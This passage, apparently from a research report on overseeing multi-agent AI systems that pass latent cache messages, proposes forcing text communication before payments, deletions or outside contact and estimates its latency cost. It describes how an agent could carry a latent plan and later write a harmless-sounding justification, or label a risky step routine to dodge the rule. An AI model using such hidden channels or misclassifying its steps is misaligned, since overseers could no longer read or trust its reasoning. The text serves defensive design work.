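A platform could allow latent messages for routine work but require text before an agent makes a payment, deletes files or contacts someone outside the system. The closest tested design is in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), where a single agent switches between latent reasoning and text-based tool use. The paper doesn't test a rule that forces agents to communicate in text when the stakes are high.

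If agents must send high-stakes messages as text, the average delay depends on how many messages are high-stakes. At the speeds Fu and colleagues measured for text and Cache-to-Cache, sending 5 per cent of messages as text would make the average time 13 per cent longer than using Cache-to-Cache for every message. Sending half as text would make it about 2.3 times as long. Real high-stakes messages would probably be longer than the ones measured and take more time.

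The rule would prohibit latent messages at the moment of decision, but it would not remove the influence of earlier ones. An agent could receive a plan in latent form, keep it in its cache and later write a harmless-sounding reason for a payment. In LatentMAS, each agent's cache includes what earlier agents added, so this influence could persist through the whole chain.

To prevent this, the platform could give the final decision to an agent that has received only text, starting it with an empty cache and a written summary of the case. This takes extra time, and the summary may leave out useful details. Latent messages could still have influenced the sender of the summary, but the deciding agent would act only on the summary and its own evidence, and the overseer could read both. The platform should also decide which steps count as high-stakes based on the tools they use, such as payment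 or deletion, because an agent that classified its own steps could avoid the rule by calling a step routine.
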